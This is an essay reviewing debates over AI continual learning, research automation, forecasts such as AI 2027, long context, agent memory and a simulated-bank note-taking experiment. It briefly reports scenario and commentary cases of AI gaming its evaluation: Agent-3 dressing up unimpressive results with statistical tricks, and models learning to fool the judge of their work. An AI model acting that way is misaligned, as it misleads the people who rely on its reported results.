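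The need for local knowledge therefore implies slow growth only if developers working in a laboratory cannot perfect a system's ability to learn quickly. If they can, they could release a system that knows no firm's rules but learns them as fast as a good employee. Before it had worked anywhere, it would be broadly capable in the sense that people are. The condition could also be partly met. A laboratory might produce a fairly good learner that gets better at learning through use, in which case the cycles would be shorter than Narayanan and Kapoor expect but would still matter.

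They offer some support for the premise. They write that there may be no single breakthrough that makes learning sample-efficient in every context, and point out that in-context learning is already sample-efficient but works only for a limited set of tasks. This is a reason to doubt that a general solution exists, but it doesn't prove that there is none. In-context learning is also an awkward example for them, because it emerged when developers trained models on text, before any company used those models.

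Newman also notes that if a model becomes superhuman at programming, it might develop general skills that let it advance in other fields with little feedback. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has questioned whether future systems will need so much data. A reader of the joint article asked its two authors whether they thought it extremely unlikely that an AI could learn complex travel booking from ten examples rather than ten thousand. Their answer matters more to the dispute than how much unwritten knowledge travel agencies have.

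Narayanan's 2026 remarks on continual learning cast doubt on whether the fault lies outside the model. He said in Seoul that people who struggle with a problem improve their mental representation of it, so they can solve it much more efficiently after a night's sleep. Today's AI systems cannot do this. He had assumed that continual learning researchers would be working on it, but found that they mostly try to prevent catastrophic forgetting and focus on facts and skills, paying little attention to the underlying representations.

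He was talking about creativity, and he called his ideas hypotheses that needed testing. But the weakness he describes is inside the model and resembles Sutton and Javed's complaint that models with fixed weights don't form new concepts, so researchers could try to correct it without waiting for firms to adopt anything. In the same talk, he also said that tacit knowledge in medicine or law was among the barriers that nobody will solve in the lab. Both statements can be true if the lab can build a model that is able to learn this knowledge but can't supply the knowledge itself. In that case, how long the model took to learn it would depend heavily on what the lab had built.

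The joint article's expectation that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI already needs qualifying. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, reported mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Their example was Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for about $900, which they criticized because Google had not released the code or the logs. They also noted that students often write simple operating systems and that many versions are online. So agents may have become able to work longer on tasks that resemble their training data without becoming any better at learning an unfamiliar job.

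In some fields, slow feedback would limit how fast AI could improve, however well it learned. Sample efficiency reduces the number of lessons a system needs, but it doesn't make the result of each one arrive sooner. An insurer may not find out for two years whether a court will uphold its refusal of a claim. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and ten to fifteen years. Feedback is faster for most of what a new claims handler has to learn, because a colleague can correct mistakes the same afternoon.

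## The view that faster AI research will supply the missing ability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow progress partly because today's AI systems need so much experience to learn a job. Some forecasters reply that this need will shrink, because AI laboratories can reduce it on their own as AI does more of the research.

### Learning from less data

Scott Alexander made this case in 2025 in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. Alexander thinks this is probably because people learn more from the same amount of data. He argues that people who expect decade-long feedback loops are assuming that AI will always need as much data as it does now, or at least never need less than people do.

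He sees no reason to assume this, and treats data efficiency as "a parameter to enter into the models." He expects it to improve as AI systems gain computing power and better algorithms and contribute more to their own development. He also doesn't think it has to stop at the human level, since people's data efficiency varies by orders of magnitude. He applies the same reasoning to knowledge of society. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and he asks how data-efficient it would have to be to learn something useful from them.

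Teenagers show that a brain can learn to drive from little practice, but they have already spent sixteen years looking at the world and moving through it. A car company also has to show that its cars rarely crash, which takes many miles of testing however quickly the cars learned. Better data efficiency would therefore have saved only some of the two decades.

Researchers also disagree about whether data efficiency has been improving. Patel doubted that developers had raised it much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two opposing views. Anson Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from a given amount of data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what is called algorithmic progress is improvement in the data, such as better filtering of pretraining text. If Millidge is right,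 developers have so far had little success in raising data efficiency, which Alexander expects to rise.

### Even odds by the end of 2028

Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander's colleague, answered Patel's June 2025 essay in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He thought their only serious disagreement was over online learning, or learning continuously during use. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as a human does, while Kokotajlo gave the same odds for the end of 2028.

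He expected AI to surpass human programmers in early 2028. Algorithms would then improve faster, and faster still once AI took over the rest of AI research. So a discovery that intuitively seems due in 2032 would come later in 2028.

Discovering the missing ability in 2028 would require research to speed up a lot. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI programmers make algorithmic progress four times as fast. At that rate, the four years of research between early 2028 and early 2032 would take one year, and the discovery would come in early 2029. For it to come in 2028, AI would have to speed up more than just programming.

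Kokotajlo also assumes that more research will produce online learning. If online learning requires a long record of attempts and corrections from real jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, faster programming won't make it arrive much sooner.

### From weekly updates to better methods

In his comment, Kokotajlo wrote that the developer in the scenario gets to online learning by adding another round of training every week, and eventually every day, on new data that includes more and more real work. He called this first solution "janky" and placed it in early 2027, with more elegant methods arriving around the middle of the year.

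In January 2027 of the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is working on Agent-2, a model that never really finishes training. Each day the company updates the weights using data that the previous day's version generated. It also trains the model on video games, programming and research tasks, and pays billions of dollars to the equivalent of about 20,000 full-time workers to record themselves doing long tasks. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, so the model can gain work experience only at OpenBrain.

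In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain develop two better methods. One lets the model think and remember in an internal form that carries more information than written notes. The other lets it learn more efficiently from tasks it has solved with great effort. The resulting model, Agent-3, is a superhuman programmer. It is weaker at research taste, or judging which experiments are worth running, because feedback on such choices is slow and data is scarce.

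Kokotajlo and colleagues include a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's problem in their story. OpenBrain solves it by building practice environments in which a thousand copies of Agent-3 work on research challenges and score higher for more impressive results. But Agent-3 sometimes uses statistical tricks to make unimpressive results look exciting, so scoring it on impressiveness could easily teach it to use those tricks more.

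In this story, a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human by September, even though it still needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a brain to learn a skill.

The scenario's daily updates in January 2027 are one specific guess about how online learning might begin, and the scenario isn't meant to predict each step. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but that committing to details makes a story less likely to be true.

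### Greenblatt's comparison with a human lifetime

Patel argued that reinforcement learning is unlike the way his editors improved. Ryan Greenblatt replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that the two could be quite similar. His best guess is that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. They may hear this from a colleague or judge the result themselves, and a developer could train a model on both kinds of feedback.

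Greenblatt gives two reasons why this would currently work worse for AI. Models are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for a favorable verdict, because they may then learn to fool the judge. They also learn less from each correction. He considers these differences of degree and thinks AI is improving at both. If he is right, steady improvement could eventually let a model learn the holiday-home rule from one explanation, without the kind of new principle Sutskever is looking for.

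He also put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications), and wrote that developers would soon train models with 10²⁷ operations.

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

One training run would then use as much computation as about 3,300 human lifetimes. If a model learned as much from each experience as the best human learners do, and used no more computation than a brain, a run of this size would make it vastly superhuman. Greenblatt concludes that either AI will learn less efficiently than people for some time, or each lesson will take more computation than a brain uses. He expects AI to automate AI research fully before it matches the best humans at learning on the job. Until then, developers can compensate by building practice tasks, spending more computation where feedback is scarce, and teaching one model a skill that all its copies can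 use.

The comparison suggests that a lack of computing power need not prevent anyone from building a human-like learner, but it doesn't show how to build one. It also doesn't measure how much worse AI learns, because a model learns far more facts in training than any person knows and is still slow to learn a new job. The estimate for the brain is rough. Kokotajlo and colleagues use 10²⁴ operations for a thirty-year-old, which would reduce the ratio to 1,000.

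Learning efficiency would make a great difference to the ten thousand firms that each want a system to learn their practices. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that a brain performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. Ten thousand systems that learned as efficiently as people would therefore need 3 × 10²⁶ operations for a year's apprenticeship, less than a third of one large training run. With Agent-4's efficiency, they would need as much computation as more than a thousand such runs. Even if the systems learned as efficiently as people, every firm would have to provide someone to correct its system.

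### The laboratory as the first workplace

In AI Futures Project's reply to the Princeton authors, Alexander and his colleagues expect the important early adopters to be the AI laboratories, the government and the military, and don't expect most of the economy to matter much at first. They expect AI's rapid gains in capability to come from its use inside the laboratories. Once the early adopters have superintelligent AI, they write, it can be used on other obstacles, for instance to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

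A laboratory can adopt AI much more easily than a hospital or an insurer. Regulators leave it largely alone, its staff know how to use AI, and it can put a new model to work before anyone outside has seen it. Privacy is also less of a problem because the laboratory trains the model on its own work. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that OpenBrain's large body of code makes especially relevant training data, and that it is easy to get automatic feedback on programming.

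On this view, slow adoption elsewhere doesn't hold the developer back, because the most useful place for it to deploy AI is in its own offices. The argument requires that AI be good at research inside a laboratory and that this research make AI better at learning elsewhere. There is more evidence for the first requirement than for the second.

### Research automation in 2026

Anthropic explains in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. That makes it hard for outsiders to check. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

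Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures, according to which its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its staff's research decisions with Claude's, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also counts 3.1 workdays of agent work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not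 how many researchers they could replace, and that people still decide what needs doing.

These figures support the claim that laboratories adopt AI quickly. They are weaker evidence that laboratories make discoveries faster, since a company can produce eight times as much code without having eight times as many good ideas. As for ideas, AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 equals human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. None of these measures tests whether AI can learn a new job.

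### Whether the research loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when the developer adds no researchers or chips. In their simplest calculation, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than one:

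*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is how strongly algorithmic progress responds to research effort, estimated at about 1, and *c* is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, estimated at about 6.5. The remaining number, *e*, is how much research effort each extra unit of capability adds. It has to be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

Cunningham and his co-authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each additional point would therefore have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speedup, which is 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, the speedup would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham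 and his co-authors also think the engineers very probably overestimated their speedup.

The average may hide a recent increase. AI Futures Project infers from Anthropic's staff surveys that the speedup was 1.25 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four times with Mythos Preview seven months later. The group assumes that the index rises 15 points a year, or about nine points in seven months, so the speedup grew by about 14 percent per point, which is close to the threshold. This estimate may be too high, because Mythos Preview was above the usual trend and coding is only part of research. It may also be too low, because the earlier figure came only from heavy users of Claude Code, who probably gained more than their colleagues.

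Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect to grow and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Kokotajlo's forecast does not strictly depend on such an acceleration. Laboratories keep adding staff and chips, and AI that made their research several times faster could bring a discovery forward by years, even if progress would slow again without the added staff and chips.

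### The latest forecasts

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for a milestone called the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast, the date by which he gives even odds of reaching the milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

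In a later update, AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly and estimated that reality is moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. The update includes a simple extrapolation based on Kokotajlo's estimates that AI now doubles the speed of coding, that the added speed doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. On these estimates, the added speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

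A mid-2028 date for the coder leaves Kokotajlo's answer to Patel roughly unchanged if online learning still follows within the same year. But the April change was based mostly on evidence about coding, such as the length of programming tasks that models can complete and the revenue of coding tools. That evidence is relevant to online learning only if faster coding leads to it.

Lifland partly allows for this problem. The group assumes in its model that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. He guesses that a better treatment of data would lengthen the timelines a bit, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't fully rely on it in much of the economy, and would lengthen the timelines a lot.

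The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down and wants mandatory safety rules. If that happens, the dates could be later than forecast even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

### From AI research to other jobs

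An AI that is excellent at AI research would still lack an insurer's local knowledge. This does little to weaken the forecasters' argument, as long as the AI can pick up that knowledge as quickly as a new employee does.

A stronger objection to this view is that faster AI research might not improve models' ability to learn. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Because only the narrow ones speed up further AI research, AI could improve very quickly at software and mathematics but slowly at messier work. They consider this more likely in the near term than faster progress in everything. They suggest that research agents might keep raising benchmark scores without finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments.

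Progress could also come in spurts. AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, as when engineers make an existing model run faster, and helps less with designing new architectures. If a better learner requires a new architecture, the easy improvements may run out before anyone finds it.

But Cunningham and his co-authors describe how narrow progress could become broad. A system used only to improve benchmark scores might find a highly sample-efficient algorithm that updates a model's weights during deployment. Kokotajlo predicts something similar, but Cunningham and his co-authors mention it only as a possibility and give no date.

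A laboratory could look for such an algorithm without any customers. It could invent a company with unusual rules, keep those rules out of the training data, and count how many corrections a model needs before it follows them. Research agents could then try thousands of methods to reduce that number. The holiday-home exception would suit this test well because the laboratory can write the rule and check whether the model follows it. The reviewer's sense that a late claim looks dishonest would be much harder to include, because the laboratory would have to know what makes a claim look that way, and the reviewer can't explain it.

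## The view that long context and written memory are enough

A language model can already learn the insurer's holiday-home rule from one explanation and use it until the session ends. Some people at AI companies therefore think that longer sessions and good notes could do most of what on-the-job learning does for people, without changing the model's weights after release.

### Six months in the context window

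Patel rejects this view but set out the case for it in his June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people. Optimists reply that a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, and that what matters to users is how well the model learns within a session, which has been improving. People often say that a new employee only becomes useful after six months. If those six months of experience fitted into the context window, the model could start every session with them.

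The context window would have to grow for this to work. Suppose a trainee claims handler reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day. Over six months, or about 125 working days, that comes to 3.75 million tokens, nearly four times Anthropic's current window. A video editor who works with one hour of video a day, at a million tokens per hour, would need 125 million tokens over the same period.

Dario Amodei made the case for context on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that models already learn in two ways. Training gives them very broad knowledge and skills, which they keep, and in-context learning works like human on-the-job learning, "but a little weaker and a little short term." He pointed out that he would need days or weeks to read a million words. He thought these two kinds of learning might be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center" and would in any case bring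 in trillions of dollars.

Amodei's main example was programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. He said that Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at the company is not one of people's main complaints about it.

Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory. By contrast, nobody has written down the insurer's holiday-home exception. Amodei's reply about video editing partly addresses this objection. He imagined an AI that could watch Patel's earlier interviews, read viewers' comments on them, study the edit history, and question Patel and his staff. A claims system that asked a reviewer before refusing a late claim would learn the exception in the same way, but it would still have trouble with judgments the reviewer can't explain.

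Amodei gave roughly even odds that within one to three years an AI would match a human editor with six months' experience. He was at least 95 percent confident it would happen within ten years. He thought one obstacle was that models could not yet use a computer reliably enough.

Patel and Amodei also disagreed about how hard it is to lengthen the context. Patel said windows had grown from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo but had stayed in roughly the same range since. He added that users found models got worse when the context became very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem, not a research problem. He said developers have to train on longer contexts and find enough memory to run them.

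Amodei said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two, but he expected most of the benefits to arrive without it. He has also suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI systems safe. Anthropic sells access to models with fixed weights, so he has a commercial reason to think that such models are enough.

### How models keep notes

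The memory in Anthropic's chat product is a separate database. As Transformer explains, Claude looks things up in it much as it would in an attached file. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, usually keep notes in a folder of text files that they can search, read and edit.

Agents also summarize long sessions, a process called compaction that Patel complained about in Claude Code. Anthropic treats compaction as separate from memory. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's research, Anthropic uses "agent memory" only for knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. Its definition also excludes in-context learning and changes to the weights.

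In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature called dreaming, which its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and tidies the notes. It does not change the model's weights, unlike the practice in simulations that Patel also calls dreaming. The Decoder reports that the process can read up to 100 past sessions along with the existing notes. It writes a new set of notes without the duplicates and outdated entries, and keeps the old set in case something goes wrong.

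Compaction covers one agent's conversation, whereas dreaming can combine the experience of several agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If five claims agents each received a correction about a holiday home, dreaming could turn the corrections into one rule for all five agents.

Agents need such a review because they have to take notes before they know what will matter later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines this problem, partly with the video game Pokémon Red, in which players collect badges by defeating opponents. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian account of the research, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote down almost everything. After about 10,000 steps, it had one badge and 413 files containing nearly a million characters of notes, many of them out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps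 creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, wrote ten files with about 43,000 characters and won four badges. It recorded strategies and lessons but not facts that it could read off the screen, such as how much money it had.

This comparison can't show how much the better notes helped, because Fable 5 is also stronger in other ways. Thomas adds in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic described only one game per model.

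Another game offers better evidence because only the notes differed. Claude had to cross a cave from west to east, but it wrongly noted that a building by the western entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. With this note in memory, it fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic ran the dreaming process on the same notes, and Claude compared them with the session log and corrected the mistake. It then crossed the cave and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single example, but it shows how an agent can keep repeating an error when it treats its own notes as fact, and how reviewing them can stop this.

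Anthropic also tested whether dreaming could organize a company's internal documents, using about 350,000 from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. They contained roughly 420 million tokens, 420 times as many as fit into the context window. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports that Claude worked through them in 128 sessions and built a wiki of linked pages. The wiki raised its score on a 25-question test from 13 to 48 percent. In a separate test on documents about company mergers, Claude answered 87 percent of questions that required several sources when it used its own wiki, and 73 percent when it searched the documents directly.

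The gain on the Stainless documents was large, but Claude still got more than half the questions wrong. Both tests also covered knowledge that somebody had already written down. An insurer could use the same method to make its manuals and old files easier to search, but the holiday-home rule would appear in the wiki only if Claude could infer it from past decisions.

### Douglas's forecast for 2026

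Sholto Douglas predicted on the *No Priors* podcast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026).

By early November, deployed models did not yet learn on the job in the sense most researchers give the term. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, a column from October, says that developers still freeze a model's weights before release and have not yet shipped models that update themselves. The columnist guesses that safety concerns are probably holding them back. Google Research's *The sleep framework* was still presenting new methods as research that month.

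Douglas's forecast has until the end of December to come true, and it looks more likely to if notes count as continual learning, as Gradient Flow thinks they do. Anthropic's agents can now keep lessons between sessions, correct them and share them. But "satisfying" is a matter of judgment, and a score of 48 percent on a company's own documents would not satisfy many employers.

### The simulated bank

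Tablan and colleagues tested more directly whether notes let an agent learn from its work, in an experiment published in July 2026. Their agents did the banking tasks in τ-bench, a public benchmark. Another language model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent answers questions and changes records in a database. Software counts a task as solved if the database ends up in the right state. The agent starts without any of the bank's rules and has to search the policy documents for them.

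The agent wrote its notes after each conversation, mostly as rules that paired a situation with the right action. In one version of the experiment, it found out only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could write down what to avoid but not what to do. In the other version, it also saw the correct actions after a failure, and the software rejected any rule that left out an important detail. When a new customer arrived, the agent got a reminder to search its notes, but the right note was not added to its context automatically.

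The researchers ran 97 tasks four times each. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No notes | Notes after a pass-or-fail verdict | Notes after corrections | The other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | not tested | 39.7 | 31.4 |

A verdict alone raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Without notes, neither model improved across attempts. Claude's average with corrections was close to the roughly 40 percent that the best models reach when given the essential documents in advance.

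Corrections helped most with tasks that were too hard for the model alone. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without notes, it solved 22 at least once with corrections but only 5 with verdicts. A verdict is little help until the agent happens to find the right answer. But after a success, the agent that learned from verdicts succeeded again on the next attempt 88 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the agent that received corrections. This may be because the agent that learned from verdicts had mostly solved easier tasks.

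In the last column, each model could read the other's finished notes but couldn't add to them. Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own. Claude gained less from Mistral's notes, mainly because Mistral had solved only 7 tasks that Claude never solved alone, compared with 49 that Claude had solved and Mistral never did alone. With the other's notes, each model succeeded in about 31 percent of its attempts at the tasks that only the other had solved.

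In Patel's saxophone comparison, students who have never played can't learn from one another's notes. In this case, one model wrote down what it had learned, and another used the notes to do tasks it had never managed before. The bank's rules can be put into words, so an agent that already knows how to handle a customer only needs to be told which card or account to choose, whereas a written description of how to blow into a saxophone doesn't give anyone the skill.

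Employers will probably see smaller gains, because real feedback is often late, missing or wrong. The researchers also ran each version only once, on one kind of work. They have a commercial interest in the memory system, but have released their data and software for others to check.

The tasks were repeated, so a skeptic could say the notes simply stored the answers. Tablan and his co-authors reply that the simulated customer behaved a little differently each time, so the agent had to recognize when a rule applied. They add that stored answers would probably not have helped a different model so much.

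But the experiment gives little sign that the agents improved at banking in general. They attempted every task once before repeating any, so when they first reached the last few tasks, their notes held lessons from most of the others. Yet their success rate on first attempts was no better than without notes. The researchers suspect this is because each task depends on its own rule. In a claims office, by contrast, people expect someone who has handled a hundred kinds of claim to do better on the next kind.

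### The memory cost of long context

Patel's objection to very long contexts starts with how a model stores its context. For each token, the model keeps a set of numbers that it uses to process later tokens. These numbers make up the key-value cache. In his June essay, Patel gives the example of Llama 3 70B, an older, freely available model from Meta, whose cache grows by 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits, with each token.

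To find the equivalent figure for training, he divides the size of the finished model by the amount of text it trained on. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens.

(70 billion × 16 bits) ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

2.6 million bits ÷ 0.075 bits ≈ 35 million

The model therefore stores about 35 million times as much per token in its context as in its weights. Patel thinks this helps explain why models learn from so few examples in context and need so many in training. It also means that long contexts need a lot of memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would take about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the model's own 140 gigabytes. The claims trainee's six months would need 1.2 terabytes. Many customers can share one copy of the weights, but each firm would need its own cache for its history.

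These figures measure storage rather than learning. The cache holds much that the model will never use, and much of the training text repeats earlier material. The figures also depend on the model's design. Patel mentions methods that compress the cache or let the model use only part of it, and says he doesn't consider architecture the fundamental obstacle.

An insurer can also avoid most of the cost by storing lessons as notes. A file of a thousand short rules is far shorter than six months of transcripts, and the model needs only the relevant rules in its context. Patel's arithmetic therefore counts against keeping everything in context, but it doesn't show that lessons have to go into the weights.

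He has another objection that applies to any complete record. When people learn a job, they forget most of what happened and keep a few insights, and he thinks this compression helps them generalize. He points out that some people who remember random numbers for years have trouble with abstractions and metaphors. Better notes might have fixed Sonnet 3.7's problem with its 413 files, so that case may not support him. Fable 5 kept far fewer files, and its weights didn't change during the game either.

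### What gets lost in compression

A model that writes summaries often leaves out the wrong things. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (2026), a study by Zahn and Chana that Tablan and colleagues cite, found that compaction lost 60 percent of the facts in a model's context and dropped rules about how the model should behave, without any warning. Suppose a supervisor tells a claims agent in the morning never to refuse a claim without asking a reviewer. If a summary at noon omits that instruction, the agent may start sending out refusals without anyone at the insurer knowing why.

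Separate notes can fail too. Tablan and his co-authors mention a benchmark of aging agents in which two problems were common. The agents mixed up similar notes, and when a fact changed, they didn't update every note that depended on it. If the insurer extended its reporting deadline from thirty days to sixty, the agent might update the general rule but leave "thirty days" in the note on holiday homes.

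Supporters of written memory can reply that these losses are avoidable as long as the original records survive. Claude found its mistake in the cave because it could check the notes against the log. If compaction drops an instruction, a later review could restore it in the same way, though some customers might already have received refusals by then. Reviews also cost money. As Portfolio notes, maintaining the memory takes considerable computing power, and too much information can still overload the system.

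### Whether a fixed model can learn new concepts

Steven Byrnes, whose comparison with immigrants Patel borrowed, objects more fundamentally. He doubts that a model could learn from its notes as a person does, even if it could keep perfect ones in an unlimited context.

Byrnes's argument starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to imitate text that people wrote. Some of those people were learning as they wrote, and the connections in their brains changed over weeks or months. To imitate them fully, a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effects of those changes through temporary activity alone. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, and concludes that no amount of imitation can teach a model to learn continually.

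Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra. He predicts that a model trained only on texts that don't mention the subject or anything derived from it could not solve hard problems that go beyond the textbooks, even with several of those textbooks in its context. The ideas build on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors, for example, without first understanding how to multiply a matrix. But the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and it starts with the same weights every time, unlike a human student, who has changed by the tenth reading of a chapter.

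One reply is that the model can write as it thinks. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits its own way of processing text, and use that explanation to understand the next idea. Writing each passage gives it more steps of computation than a single pass through its layers. Byrnes answers that the explanation is just more text that the model has to understand with its old weights. His critics think training could teach a model to write explanations that it can understand quickly. Nobody has run the experiment to test this, which would require training a large model on carefully filtered text.

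The critics' reply depends on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results rather than for resembling human text. Commenters on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, disagreed about whether Byrnes had ruled this out. One thought he had shown that reinforcement learning can't turn an imitator into a continual learner. Another pointed out that Byrnes believes no change to later training could do this, but had explicitly left the question open. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, and they could reward a model for writing notes that help it in later sessions.

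Even if Byrnes is right, an insurer could teach a fixed model many of its rules. The holiday-home exception combines ideas that any current model already has, such as a deadline, a second home and the date someone discovers damage. His objection matters more for work that requires new concepts, such as some scientific research. It may also apply to the reviewer who can tell an honest late claim from a dishonest one. If that reviewer has learned to notice a pattern that has no name, a model would have to form the same concept from examples. A longer context or tidier notes would not guarantee that it could.

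## Does missing workplace knowledge explain why AI underperforms at work?

Patel and the Princeton researchers disagree about the remedy, but both assume that AI disappoints at work largely because it lacks the knowledge people pick up there. Other explanations are possible. Models may not be capable enough in general, or may perform the same task inconsistently. Users may set them up poorly, and organizations may be slow to adopt what already works. The cause matters because better memory would do little to fix a claims system that misreads dates, and it would not help at all if a manager refused to use the system.

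### Replies to Patel's podcast examples

In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Patel that learning on the job is very useful, and he also doubted that firms would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress in AI. But he thought something else limits AI on most useful tasks. In programming, for example, he said that models in June 2025 could not match what a person does in three hours, because they were bad at working independently or "generally dumb/confused." A year's memories of the company would not help a programmer who is confused in that way.

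Greenblatt thought a lack of learning might well be the main problem with Patel's podcast tasks, but that it was easy to fix. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the work) plus a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and the model could run the training itself. Companies hadn't turned this into a convenient product. He guessed that developers hadn't tried anything more ambitious because they could get larger gains elsewhere with less effort.

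His point about programming is dated, because agents can now do days of engineering work without help. If weak general ability was the main obstacle in 2025, it should matter less today, and missing local knowledge should account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that much of the trouble was a "Skill Issue" on the user's side. Patel had found that a model wrote well once it had seen a few paragraphs he had rewritten. Mowshowitz asked why he didn't save such examples and put them in the context at the start of every session. He thought there was an equally simple way to stop Claude Code from undoing hard-won improvements. Programmers explain odd code in a comment next to it, and a model would see the comment whenever it was about to remove the code. He said he didn't know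 whether this worked yet.

Mowshowitz and Patel agree about the diagnosis more than they seem to, since both think the model lacked knowledge of Patel's style. If twenty saved examples could restore what the model had learned by the end of a good session, it lacked that knowledge only because nobody had saved it.

Mowshowitz also compared what employers invest in training people with what they invest in setting up AI. American doctors complete college, medical school and several years of residency, and many other employees take years to earn back their cost. A hundred hours of building tools is very little by that standard. Mowshowitz does not blame Patel or most firms for stopping there, because models are improving so quickly that a large investment in one of them makes little sense. Firms may therefore be making a reasonable choice when they leave AI poorly set up, and they may keep doing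 so for as long as models improve rapidly.

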